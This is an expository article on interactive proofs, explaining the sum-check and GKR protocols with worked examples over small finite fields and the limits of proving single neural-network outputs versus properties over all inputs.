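# Doubly-efficient interactive proofs, and why proving one output of a neural network does not prove how it behaves on every input

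## What is the difference between proving one output and proving a rule about every input?

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a mathematical statement is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and has much less computing power, but it can ask questions, some of them chosen at random. Computer scientists devised these protocols in 1985 as part of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. In a *doubly-efficient* interactive proof, the prover needs only polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of the input's length, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

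Proving one output is useful to someone who rents computers. Walfish and Blumberg review the usual ways to check a rented machine's work in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. The client can run the job on several machines, which helps only if the machines do not share a fault. Redoing a small sample catches errors only if they are frequent, and trusted hardware helps only if it works correctly. A proof needs none of these assumptions, because "this program, run on this input, gives that output" is a mathematical statement.

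If the program is a neural network, the client gets a proof that the network produced the answer. This proof is useful, but much of the worry about neural networks concerns inputs that nobody has tried yet, and a proof about one answer doesn't show how the network behaves on those inputs.

### Two statements about one small network

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from a network that fits on one line. It takes a number x, doubles it, adds one, and replaces a negative result by zero:

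C(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

Here are two true statements about it.

| | Single-run claim | Universal claim |
|---|---|---|
| General form | C(x) = y | for all x in X, φ(x, C(x)) |
| For this network | C(0.75) = 2.5 | for all x from −1 to 1, C(x) ≤ 3 |

In the universal claim, X is a set of inputs and φ (the Greek letter phi) is a test that is either true or false for a given input and its output. In this example, the test is "the output is at most 3".

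Anyone can settle the single-run claim by running the network once. Lowering the limit from 3 to 2 makes the universal claim false. The input 0.75 is a *counterexample*, an input that violates the claim, because its output is 2.5. But a tester who tried only −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would get the outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2, all within the limit, and would have no evidence that the claim is false. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), testing remains crucial for critical systems but cannot provide formal guarantees.

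The original claim, with the limit at 3, can be proved. The output never falls as x rises, so it is largest at x = 1, where it equals 3. This proof covers infinitely many inputs because it relies on the shape of the function. It is easy only because the network is tiny; for networks in general, the problem is coNP-hard, a term explained below. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but there are usually still too many to check one by one. Albarghouthi's standard example is a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two shades, there would be 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236.

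Real universal claims look much like the toy one. Albarghouthi writes them with a *precondition*, which fixes the set X, and a *postcondition*, which is the test. One well-studied claim is about a network that steers an aircraft away from others and picks the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast, then the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500. The most common kind of claim is robustness, which requires, for example, that every picture that differs only slightly from a given picture of a dog also get the label "dog". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes universal claims as x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out, which means that every input in the set D_in leads to an output in the set D_out.

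To prove a rule about every input, someone must first state the rule mathematically. Nobody can define correct translation from English into Hindi this way, so there is no way to prove that a network translates every sentence correctly. Albarghouthi thinks finding the right properties is harder than verifying them.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of a yearly contest for tools that check claims about every input. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or that it is violated, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the organisers take the input offered by the tool that reported a violation and run the network on it. If the output breaks the property, the dispute is settled. A tool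 that reports that the property holds does not have to provide comparable evidence, and no single input could prove its claim.

Two programs can compute different outputs from the same network and input because they round arithmetic differently. The 2026 organisers therefore check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and they keep a separate category for inputs whose outputs break the property only if a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed. For the same reason, the C in both statements has to stand for an exact procedure, including how it rounds.

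### What an interactive proof promises

The same definitions apply whether the prover wants to establish one output or a rule about every input. *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, a popular introduction (Goldreich, 2025), gives two conditions.

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, some strategy for the prover makes the verifier accept with probability 1.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover does.

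The *honest prover* is the one that follows the prescribed strategy on a true statement. It appears only in the completeness condition. Soundness covers every possible prover strategy.

The *soundness error* of a protocol is the chance that the verifier accepts a false statement. If this error is 1/2, the verifier can reduce it by running the protocol k times with fresh random choices and accepting only if every run succeeds. The error then falls to 2^−k, as Goldreich (2017) explains in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*. Twenty runs bring it below one in a million, and a hundred bring it to about 10⁻³⁰. The probability is over the verifier's own coin tosses. It doesn't measure how trustworthy the prover is or depend on how often provers cheat, so the verifier has to trust only its coins.

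The verifier needs random coin tosses because, without them, the prover could predict every question, write out the whole conversation in advance, and send it as a single message. The exchange would then be no more powerful than an ordinary written proof.

A *proof*, in the strict sense, is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an *argument* is sound only against provers whose computing power is bounded. Thaler's 2022 monograph explains that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument, as long as finding one would take exorbitant computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls the stronger guarantee *statistical* soundness and the weaker one *computational* soundness. Arguments rely on an assumption that some problem, typically one from cryptography, is hard to solve. In return, they can be more efficient, for instance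 by requiring less communication between the parties. Running many copies of a proof in parallel reduces its error just as running them in sequence does, but parallel repetition does not always work for an argument.

### Circuits, fields and classes of problems

Most of the protocols relevant here work on an *arithmetic circuit*, which is a computation arranged in layers of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The circuit's *size* S is the number of gates, and its *depth* D is the number of layers. Adding eight numbers takes seven gates in any arrangement. If the gates form a chain, with each one using the previous gate's result, the depth is 7. If they add pairs, and then pairs of pairs, the depth is 3. Depth measures how long a computation would take with unlimited parallel processors, and it accounts for a large part of the verifier's work in GKR, the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser,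 Kalai and Rothblum. In the small network above, 2x + 1 needs one multiplication and one addition. Replacing negative numbers with zero is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so that step needs extra machinery.

The numbers in these circuits usually come from a *finite field*, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The whole numbers from 0 to 6 form one if every sum, difference and product is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. Then 5 + 4 = 2, and 5 × 3 = 1, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 3. Real protocols use far larger fields. Field arithmetic is exact, which removes the rounding problem, but someone must first convert the network's decimals into field elements.

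How hard a statement is to prove depends on the kind of question behind it. Goldreich's running example is a system of conditions on non-negative whole numbers:

x + y + z = 2,  x − y ≥ 0,  2y + z ≤ 2,  z ≤ 1

The system has a solution, x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, which anybody can check in seconds. Anybody could also check a solution to a system of 100 equations in 100 variables in seconds, although finding one might be infeasible. A short piece of evidence like this is called a *witness*.

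Adding the condition x ≤ 0 leaves no solution. One failed attempt doesn't prove this, because another attempt might succeed. In this small case, a short argument proves it: x must be 0, so y must be 0, so z must be 2, which the last condition forbids. For large systems, nobody knows a kind of short witness that always exists when there is no solution, and most researchers believe there is none. "No solution exists" is a universal claim. It means that every assignment of numbers breaks at least one condition, so a solution would be a counterexample.

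Complexity theorists sort such questions into classes:

- P: yes/no questions that an ordinary algorithm answers in polynomial time.
- BPP: the same for algorithms that toss coins and may err with small probability. It contains P, and theorists treat it as the practical limit of what computers can do.
- NP: questions whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that are quick to check. "Does this system have a solution?" is one.
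- coNP: questions whose "no" answers have them. "Is this system free of solutions?" is one, and so is "does this network obey the rule on every input?", where the witness for "no" is a counterexample. A problem is *coNP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in coNP.
- #P (pronounced "sharp P"): counting problems, such as how many solutions a system has. Goldreich's system has three.
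- PSPACE: questions that a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. All the yes/no classes above lie inside it.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though almost everyone in the field expects that they do. If they were equal, finding a witness would be about as easy as checking one, and Goldreich remarks that the notion of a proof would then lose its point.

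### From all-powerful provers to ordinary computers

Two groups independently introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff compared NP proofs to those that can be written down in a book, and interactive proofs to those that a lecturer can explain in class, where listeners interrupt with questions. They gave the prover infinite computing power and stated that the length of its computation did not matter as long as the verifier's part was easy. László Babai called the verifier King Arthur and the prover Merlin. His retrospective, *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted".

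For some years nobody knew how much interaction added to NP. Then, around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, followed by Shamir, showed that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Babai, Fortnow and Lund note that the converse was already known, so IP, the class of everything provable by interaction, equals PSPACE. Interactive proofs therefore cover claims with no known short witness, such as the claim that a system of equations has no solution. They also cover universal claims about networks, at least when the inputs are strings of a fixed, moderate length. Those claims are in PSPACE because a machine can try the inputs one at a time and erase its notes after each, which may take a very long time but needs little memory.

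So interaction can, in principle, prove a rule about every input, but the honest prover needs a very long time to do it. In *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the prover's running time in these protocols at 2 to a power of at least order s log s, where s is the memory that the original computation uses. Ignoring constants, a computation that uses 100 bits of memory would take the prover about 10^200 steps. Chen and colleagues call such systems "completely impractical".

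The honest prover's running time matters even though soundness must hold against provers of any strength. Soundness only protects the verifier from accepting false statements, so a verifier that rejected everything would be perfectly sound. For true statements to be accepted, the honest prover has to prove them on a real machine. If that takes longer than the age of the universe, the protocol is useless, even though it is sound. Limiting the honest prover's running time doesn't weaken security, because soundness must still hold against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

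In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked for provers that are ordinary computers, or "muggles", after the people without magic in Harry Potter. The full version, *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), gives the example of projects that farm out work to volunteers' home computers, such as the search for Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two). A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a range of numbers contains none. The organisers want to catch this without repeating the search, and an honest volunteer should not have to do much more computation than the search itself requires.

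Cryptographers had already worked with polynomial-time provers, but those provers had secret information, such as the factors of a large number they had chosen themselves. A volunteer who is given a task by someone else has no such secret. Even for a computation that uses only about log n bits of memory on an input of length n, the formula above gives roughly n^(log log n) steps for the older protocols, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

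A *doubly-efficient* proof therefore has an honest prover that runs in polynomial time and a verifier that runs in nearly linear time, and its soundness is still unconditional. The limit on the prover confines these proofs to questions in BPP, which the verifier could answer alone in polynomial time, so the verifier gains only by saving time, though the saving can be large. On an input of a million symbols, a computation whose time grows with the cube of the length takes 10^18 steps, or about thirty years at a billion steps a second, while reading the input takes a thousandth of a second. To build doubly-efficient proofs, Goldwasser and colleagues kept the sum-check protocol, the main algebraic tool of the 1990 results, and found a way to use it that an ordinary computer could carry out.

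## How can a weak verifier check a sum with too many terms to add?

The sum-check protocol proves claims of one particular form. Take a polynomial g in m variables over a finite field F. The prover asserts that the values of g, added over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1, come to a total T:

Σ g(x₁, …, xₘ) = T, where the sum runs over all (x₁, …, xₘ) in {0,1}^m

With 100 variables the sum has 2^100 terms, and a computer that added a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. The verifier instead receives 100 short messages, does a little arithmetic on each, and computes g once, at a random point.

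Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists had generally thought interaction added little to NP, and that the hardest problems in coNP had no interactive proofs. Fortnow and Sipser had even constructed a hypothetical setting in which every computer can consult a certain oracle and some coNP problems have no interactive proofs.

### From a table to a polynomial

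Most data come as tables, so somebody has to turn a table into a polynomial first. Take a table with 2^m entries and label each entry with a string w of m bits, so that f(w) is the entry with label w. The *multilinear extension* of the table is the polynomial

f̃(r₁, …, rₘ) = Σ_w f(w) · Π_i ( r_i w_i + (1 − r_i)(1 − w_i) )

If r is a string of bits, the product equals 1 for w = r and 0 for every other w, because any mismatched bit makes a factor zero. So f̃ matches the table at every label. It is also defined at points such as (2, 4), where the table has no entry. f̃ is multilinear, meaning that no variable has an exponent above one, and it is the only multilinear polynomial that matches the table. Any low-degree polynomial that matches a table in this way is called a *low-degree extension*.

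Here is a table with four entries, over the integers modulo 97: f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 4 and f(1,1) = 9. The formula gives

f̃(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂

and its value at (2, 4) is 37. Now change the last entry from 9 to 10. The extension gains a term x₁x₂, and its value at (2, 4) becomes 45. The old and new extensions agree only where x₁ or x₂ is zero, which is 193 of the 9,409 points. Somebody who compares the two tables at one random entry notices the change a quarter of the time. Somebody who compares the extensions at one random point notices it 98% of the time.

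This works for polynomials in general. The *total degree* of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, stated in Georgetown University's *Lecture 3*, two different polynomials of total degree at most D agree at a random point with probability at most D/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. In the example, D is 2 and |F| is 97, so the two polynomials can agree on at most 194 of the 9,409 points, one more than the true count. With a single variable, the lemma holds because the difference of the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most D, which has at most D roots.

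### One variable at a time

Let d be the highest exponent of any variable in g. The protocol takes m rounds, one for each variable. When round i begins, the variables x₁, …, x_{i−1} already have random values r₁, …, r_{i−1}.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g_i(t) in one variable. An honest prover computes it by putting t in place of x_i and adding g over all 0/1 settings of the variables that come after.
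2. The verifier checks that g_i has degree at most d and that g_i(0) + g_i(1) equals the current claim. The current claim is T in round 1 and g_{i−1}(r_{i−1}) in every later round.
3. The verifier draws r_i at random from the whole field and sends it to the prover. The number g_i(r_i) becomes the new claim.

After round m, every variable has a value. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₘ) on its own and accepts only if the result equals g_m(r_m). Each round replaces the current claim with one about a sum half as long, until only one term is left.

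Take g = x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃ + x₁, again modulo 97. Its values at the eight 0/1 points add up to 12. For the first message, the prover sets x₁ = t and adds the values of g at the four 0/1 settings of x₂ and x₃. These values are t, t, 2t and 2t + 3, so the message is 6t + 3.

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Verifier draws | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6t + 3 | 3 + 9 = 12 | r₁ = 5 | 33 |
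| 2 | 13t + 10 | 10 + 23 = 33 | r₂ = 7 | 101, which is 4 |
| 3 | 21t + 40 | 40 + 61 = 101, which is 4 | r₃ = 2 | 82 |

Finally, the verifier computes g(5, 7, 2) = 35 + 42 + 5 = 82. This matches the last claim, so the verifier accepts the total of 12.

### How the verifier catches a false total

Suppose the prover claims 13 instead. The verifier would reject the true line, 6t + 3, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 7t + 3, whose values add up to 3 + 10 = 13. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at t = 0. When the verifier draws 5, the prover's line gives 38 and the true line gives 33. The prover now has to defend a new false statement, that the four remaining terms add up to 38.

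The prover can keep cheating in the later rounds. In round 2 it sends 18t + 10, which passes because 10 + 28 = 38. The verifier draws 7, which makes the new claim 39, though the true value is 4. In round 3 the prover sends 56t + 40, which also passes, and the verifier's draw of 2 makes the claim 55. The verifier then computes g(5, 7, 2), gets 82 instead of 55, and rejects.

If r₁ had been 0, both lines would have given 3, and the new claim would have been true. The prover could then have answered honestly in the remaining rounds and had its false total of 13 accepted. The prover can choose which value of r₁ would let it succeed, but it must choose before it sees the number. Had it known that r₁ would be 5, it could have sent 49t + 79. The values of that line at 0 and 1 also add up to 13 (modulo 97), and its value at 5 is the true 33. This is why the verifier must not reveal a round's random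 number before the prover has sent the polynomial for that round.

The same reasoning gives a bound for any g. Write s_i for the polynomial that an honest prover would send in round i, given the numbers drawn so far. If the current claim is false, then s_i(0) + s_i(1) doesn't equal it, so a prover that wants to pass the check must send a different polynomial h_i. The difference between h_i and s_i has degree at most d and isn't zero, so it has at most d roots, and the random r_i hits one of them with probability at most d/|F|. If it misses, the next claim is false too. A claim that is still false after the last round disagrees with the verifier's own value of g, and the verifier rejects. The prover therefore needs a lucky draw in at least one of the m rounds, so

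soundness error ≤ m·d / |F|

Nothing in this argument limits the prover's computing power, so sum-check is a proof in the strict sense and not only an argument.

In the example, the error bound is 3/97, or about 3%, which is far too high for real use, so practical systems use much larger fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the outputs of language models and draws its sum-check challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements. With 100 variables of degree 3, the error bound is then about 10⁻³⁵. Larger fields also make the arithmetic slower. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) puts one multiplication in a 256-bit field at 40 to 100 processor cycles.

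*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) points out that the degree check is easy to overlook, but the soundness proof needs it. Without it, the cheating prover in the example could send a polynomial of degree 96 that equals 6t + 3 everywhere except at t = 1, where it is 10 instead of 9. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, and the next claim is false only if the verifier draws r₁ = 1. The verifier would therefore accept the false sum at least 96 times out of 97.

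### What each side pays

The verifier does little of the work. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so in 100 rounds with polynomials of degree 3, the prover sends 400 field elements. The verifier spends most of its time evaluating g once at the end. Until then, it needs only the limit on g's degree, since all it sends are random numbers. If even one value of g takes too long to compute, the verifier can ask the prover for the value and a further proof that it is correct, which is how GKR works through a circuit.

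The prover does much more work than the verifier. Goldreich calculates that it can prepare its message for round i from (d + 1)·2^(m−i) values of g. In the small example, this means 8, 4 and 2 evaluations in the three rounds, or 14 in total, to prove a sum of eight terms. The total is always less than (d + 1)·2^m, so for a fixed degree the prover's work is roughly proportional to the number of terms.

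The prover can use a well-known shortcut for tables. Once the verifier has drawn r₁, the prover replaces each pair of entries a and b whose labels differ only in the first bit with (1 − r₁)a + r₁b. In the four-entry table above, if r₁ is 2, the pair 3 and 4 becomes 5, and the pair 5 and 9 becomes 13. If r₂ is 4, the pair 5 and 13 then becomes 37, the value of f̃ at (2, 4). The table halves in every round, so all the rounds together take about twice as much work as the first. The same shortcut works when g is a product of a few multilinear extensions.

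The prover, however, needs enough memory to store the whole table. Dao and colleagues note that sums in practice can have billions of terms, and that methods which use less memory take longer. In Jolt, a system that proves that ordinary programs ran correctly, sum-checks take up about 65 to 70% of the proving time for a program of a billion steps. Designers accept this because the alternatives take more computation. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that fast cryptographic proof systems get their speed from using sum-check well.

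### What the variables stand for

A prover that does about 2^m steps of work may be cheap or hopeless, depending on what the m variables number.

Multiplying matrices is a cheap case. Each entry of the product of two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices A and B is a sum of 1,024 terms, and ten variables are enough to number them. The prover sends a matrix C that it says is the product. The verifier computes C̃, the multilinear extension of C, at a random point (u, v). By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, even one wrong entry in C would almost certainly make this value wrong. The right value is

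Σ_k Ã(u, k) · B̃(k, v)

with k running over the ten-bit labels, and sum-check can prove it. In the timings in Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*, the multiplication itself took 2.17 seconds by the ordinary method, the prover's additional work took 0.03 seconds, and the verifier needed 0.09 seconds. Apart from the matrix itself, the messages came to 264 bytes.

Counting triangles takes more computation but is still feasible. Suppose a table A has a 1 for each pair among 1,024 people who know each other and a 0 for every other pair. The sum of A(x, y)·A(y, z)·A(x, z) over all triples counts each triangle, meaning three people who all know each other, six times. Each person's label takes ten bits, so the sum has 30 variables and about a billion terms. If the total is zero, the protocol has proved a universal claim, that no three of these people form a triangle. For n people, the prover's time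 grows as n³ and the verifier's as n², the size of the table.

Now let the variables be the bits of a possible solution to a logical formula. The prover and verifier can turn the formula into a polynomial one connective at a time: "not y" becomes 1 − y, "y and z" becomes yz, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" becomes

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃)

This polynomial equals 1 at every solution and 0 at every other 0/1 point, so its sum over the eight points is the number of solutions, which is three. If the field is large enough, the sum is zero exactly when a formula has no solution. Modulo 97, a formula with 97 solutions would also give zero, so for n variables the field should have more than 2^n elements.

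Lund and colleagues first used this method on a different counting problem, the *permanent* of a matrix, which counts, for example, the ways to pair off N boys with N girls when only certain pairs are allowed. They credit Babai and Fortnow, and independently Shamir, with the version for formulas. Both problems are #P-complete, meaning that a fast method for either would give a fast method for every counting problem in #P. Every question in coNP reduces to such a count and therefore has an interactive proof.

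The verifier's work grows only with the length of the formula, but the prover has to account for all 2^n possible solutions of a formula with n variables. For 100 variables, this is the same sum that would take 40 trillion years. Georgetown University's slides describe this work as seemingly unavoidable, because nobody knows a faster way to count the solutions, even without having to prove the count. Proving that a formula has no solutions might be easier than counting them, and Lund and colleagues asked whether a prover could prove there are none without being able to count. The slides list a version of that question as still open.

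A bad encoding can make an easy problem take just as much computation. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, notes that converting a general computation into a formula and running sum-check on it takes the honest prover more than polynomial time. Matrix multiplication and triangle counting remain manageable because their variables index rows, columns and people, which are few enough for a computer to go through.

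For a neural network, the size of the sum depends on what the variables represent. Thirty variables are enough to number a billion gates in the circuit that computes one output. A sum with one term for every possible picture, using Albarghouthi's digit pictures in two shades, needs 784 variables, one for each pixel.

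## How does the GKR protocol certify a circuit's output?

GKR applies sum-check to sums whose variables label the gates of a circuit. The prover runs the circuit on one input, then the prover and verifier work back from the output to the input, using one sum-check for each layer. The prover's work grows with the size of the circuit, not with the number of possible inputs.

The circuit must have layers, with wires only between neighbouring layers, and each gate must combine two values. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any circuit can take this form without becoming deeper, though its size may grow to as much as its square. Layer 0 is the output and layer D is the input. Here is a circuit with three gates:

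| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 (output) | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 1 | 2 · 3 = 6 and 1 · 4 = 4 |
| 2 (input) | 2, 3, 1, 4 |

The verifier knows the circuit and the four inputs, and the prover claims that the output is 10.

### Why questions about single gates fail

*Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) begins with two simpler protocols that don't work. In the first, the verifier asks for the two values that went into the output, then for the four values that went into those, and so on down to the inputs, which it knows. This catches every lie, but the number of questions doubles at each layer and passes a billion after 30 layers.

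In the second approach, the verifier follows only one of the two input wires at each gate, chosen at random. This is fast, but a dishonest prover can put its error at a single gate near the inputs, which the verifier reaches with probability of about 1 in 2^D, where D is the number of layers. For a circuit with 20 layers, that is about one in a million.

In GKR, the verifier also asks one question per layer, but about a random point of the layer's low-degree extension. One wrong gate value changes the extension almost everywhere, as the four-entry table showed earlier, so checking a random point is very likely to reveal the error. The verifier can't compute the extension of a middle layer without running the circuit, so it has to take the value from the prover, who must then justify it with another value one layer further down.

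Goldwasser and colleagues point out that earlier methods with a similarly fast verifier needed some guarantee that the prover had fixed its whole table of values before the verifier started asking questions. GKR does not need this guarantee, and its prover never sends or commits to the values of the middle gates.

### The layer equation

Let Vᵢ be the table of gate values in layer i and Ṽᵢ its multilinear extension. Two more tables describe the wiring. The entry addᵢ(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z in layer i adds gates b and c of layer i+1, and 0 otherwise. The entry multᵢ(z, b, c) does the same for multiplication. These tables are called *wiring predicates*, and they have multilinear extensions too. Then

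Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ_{b,c} [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Ṽᵢ₊₁(b) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(b) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(c) ]

where b and c run over all gate labels in layer i+1, and addᵢ and multᵢ now stand for the extensions.

If z is a gate's label, the wiring predicates are zero for every pair of gates except the pair that feeds it, so the sum reduces to one term, which is the gate's value. The equation also holds at every other point z, because both sides are multilinear in z and agree at every label, and only one multilinear polynomial can take a given set of values at the labels.

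The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 settings, so sum-check can prove it. For a layer of about a million gates, each label has 20 bits, so the sum over two labels has 40 variables and the sum-check takes 40 rounds. The polynomial being summed has degree at most 2 in each variable, so the prover sends three numbers per round.

### From the output to the middle layer

The three-gate example again uses the integers modulo 97. Small negative numbers keep the arithmetic readable; −8, for instance, is the same as 89.

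The middle layer holds 6 at label 0 and 4 at label 1, so its extension is 6 − 2t. The output layer has only one gate, which needs no label. Its wiring predicate must be 1 for the pair p = 0, q = 1 and 0 for the other three pairs, and (1 − p)q does this. The layer equation becomes

10 = Σ_{p,q} (1 − p)q · [ (6 − 2p) + (6 − 2q) ]

In the first round the prover sends the polynomial 2p² − 12p + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 0, which add up to 10. The verifier draws p = 4, and the claim becomes −6. In the second round the prover sends 6q² − 12q, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −6. The verifier draws q = 5, and the claim becomes 90.

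To finish the sum-check, the verifier needs the value of the summed expression at p = 4, q = 5. It can compute the wiring part itself, which is (1 − 4) · 5 = −15. The rest depends on the middle layer's extension at 4 and at 5, and the verifier doesn't have that layer. So the prover sends the two values, −2 and −4, and the verifier checks that −15 · (−2 − 4) = 90.

This check shows only that the two values are consistent with the earlier messages. One claim about the output has become two claims about the middle layer, which the verifier still has to check.

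### From two claims to one

If each claim led to two more, the verifier would have to check 2^D claims at the input layer, as in Jin's first protocol. GKR therefore merges the two claims into one before moving to the next layer. Jin calls this the "2-to-1 trick" and notes that it was already common in other proof systems.

The line ℓ passes through the two points, with ℓ(0) at the first and ℓ(1) at the second. Along ℓ, the extension of the layer is a polynomial in one variable, t, whose degree is at most the number of bits in a label. The prover sends this polynomial, h. The verifier checks that h(0) and h(1) equal the two claimed values, draws a random t, and keeps only the claim that the extension equals h(t) at the point ℓ(t). For a layer of a million gates, h has degree at most 20, so 21 numbers are enough to specify it.

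In the example, the line through 4 and 5 is ℓ(t) = 4 + t, and the prover sends the polynomial −2 − 2t. Its values at t = 0 and t = 1 are −2 and −4, as claimed. The verifier draws t = 3, which leaves the claim that the middle layer's extension equals −8 at the point 7.

### From the middle layer to the inputs

The four inputs have two-bit labels, and their extension is

Ṽ₂(a, b) = 2 − a + b + 2ab

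The general layer equation would now give a sum over all 16 pairs of inputs. For circuits shaped like a tree, Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, gives a shorter one. Gate s of the middle layer multiplies inputs (s, 0) and (s, 1), so it is enough to sum over s:

Ṽ₁(z) = Σ_s β(z, s) · Ṽ₂(s, 0) · Ṽ₂(s, 1), with β(z, s) = zs + (1 − z)(1 − s)

When z and s are labels, β is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. With z = 7, the expression inside the sum is (13s − 6)(2 − s)(3 + s). The prover sends this polynomial. Its values at 0 and 1 are −36 and 28, which add up to the required −8.

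The verifier draws s = 3, where the polynomial equals −198, or −4 modulo 97. The prover sends −1 and 6 as the input extension's values at (3, 0) and (3, 1), and the verifier confirms that 33 · (−1) · 6 = −198. The prover then sends −1 + 7t as the input extension's value at each point (3, t) on the line through those two points. The verifier draws t = 4, which leaves the claim that the input extension equals 27 at (3, 4).

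The verifier has the inputs, so it can check this last claim itself by computing 2 − 3 + 4 + 24 = 27. It then accepts the output of 10. For three gates, the protocol takes much more work than running the circuit, and it saves time only on large circuits.

### A prover that claims 11

Now a dishonest prover claims that the output is 11. One way to support the claim is to act as if the second middle gate held 5 instead of 4, and then, one layer down, as if the last input were 5 instead of 4. The prover then sends what an honest prover would send for the inputs 2, 3, 1, 5. Here are both runs, with the same random draws:

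| Step | True output, 10 | False output, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim after drawing p = 4 | −6 | −21 |
| Claim after drawing q = 5 | 90 | −45 |
| Middle layer's extension at 4 and 5 | −2 and −4 | 2 and 1 |
| Claim on the line, at the point 7 | −8 | −1 |
| Claim after drawing s = 3 | −4 | −6 |
| Input extension at (3, 0) and (3, 1) | −1 and 6 | −1 and 9 |
| Claim on the line, at the point (3, 4) | 27 | 39 |
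| Verifier's own value at (3, 4) | 27 | 27 |

The false run passes every check except the last. No earlier check could fail, since 11 is the correct output for the inputs 2, 3, 1, 5. The verifier rejects at the last check because it knows that the last input is 4, not 5.

The two input extensions differ by ab, so this prover would have escaped detection if either coordinate of the final point had been zero. It could improve its chances by answering honestly as soon as the claim it has to defend happens to be true. For example, the false middle layer's extension, 6 − t, equals the true one, 6 − 2t, at t = 0, so the prover could have switched to honest answers if the line had led to the point 0.

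### How likely a false output is to survive

If the output is false, the first claim is false, and the verifier accepts only if the last claim is true. A cheating prover therefore succeeds only if a false claim turns into a true one at some step. This can happen in two places within a layer. First, the sum-check can reduce a false total to two true values. Second, if the value at either end of the line is false, the prover's polynomial is wrong, but it can still agree with the correct polynomial at the random t.

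For a layer of a million gates, the sum-check has 40 variables of degree 2, so it accepts a false claim with probability at most 80/|F|. The line step adds at most 20/|F|, because two different polynomials of degree 20 agree on at most 20 points. Over 100 such layers, the total error is at most about 10,000/|F|. With the field of 2^61 − 1 elements that Thaler used in experiments, this is about 4 in 10^15. In general, the error for a circuit of depth D and size S is of order D · log S / |F|. For the three-gate circuit, the same count gives 9/97.

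Like sum-check, GKR is a proof and not only an argument, as long as the verifier draws each random number only after receiving the prover's previous message.

Practical systems often make the protocol non-interactive. The prover computes each "random" number by hashing the messages so far, a method called the *Fiat–Shamir heuristic*. The result is at best an argument. According to *Discussion on the GKR protocol*, a note on a research forum, researchers have used GKR itself to build an example in which a malicious prover exploits this replacement. The bound above therefore does not automatically apply to a non-interactive version.

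### The theorem and its conditions

Goldwasser and colleagues state their main theorem for *log-space uniform* circuits. These are circuits that a program can write out, gate by gate, with a working memory of only about log S bits. For such a circuit with size S, depth D and n inputs:

- The honest prover's running time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's running time is n times a polynomial in D and log S, and it needs about log S bits of memory.
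- The messages have a total length of D times a power of log S.
- An honest prover with a true output always succeeds, and the soundness error is at most 1/2.

Goldreich gives a tighter bound of about n + D steps for the verifier, ignoring logarithmic factors, with about D · log n rounds. The verifier does a little work for each of the D layers, which accounts for the D term, and reads the n inputs only for the last check, which accounts for the n term. If it can get the value of the input's extension from a source it trusts, it doesn't have to read the input, and the n term disappears.

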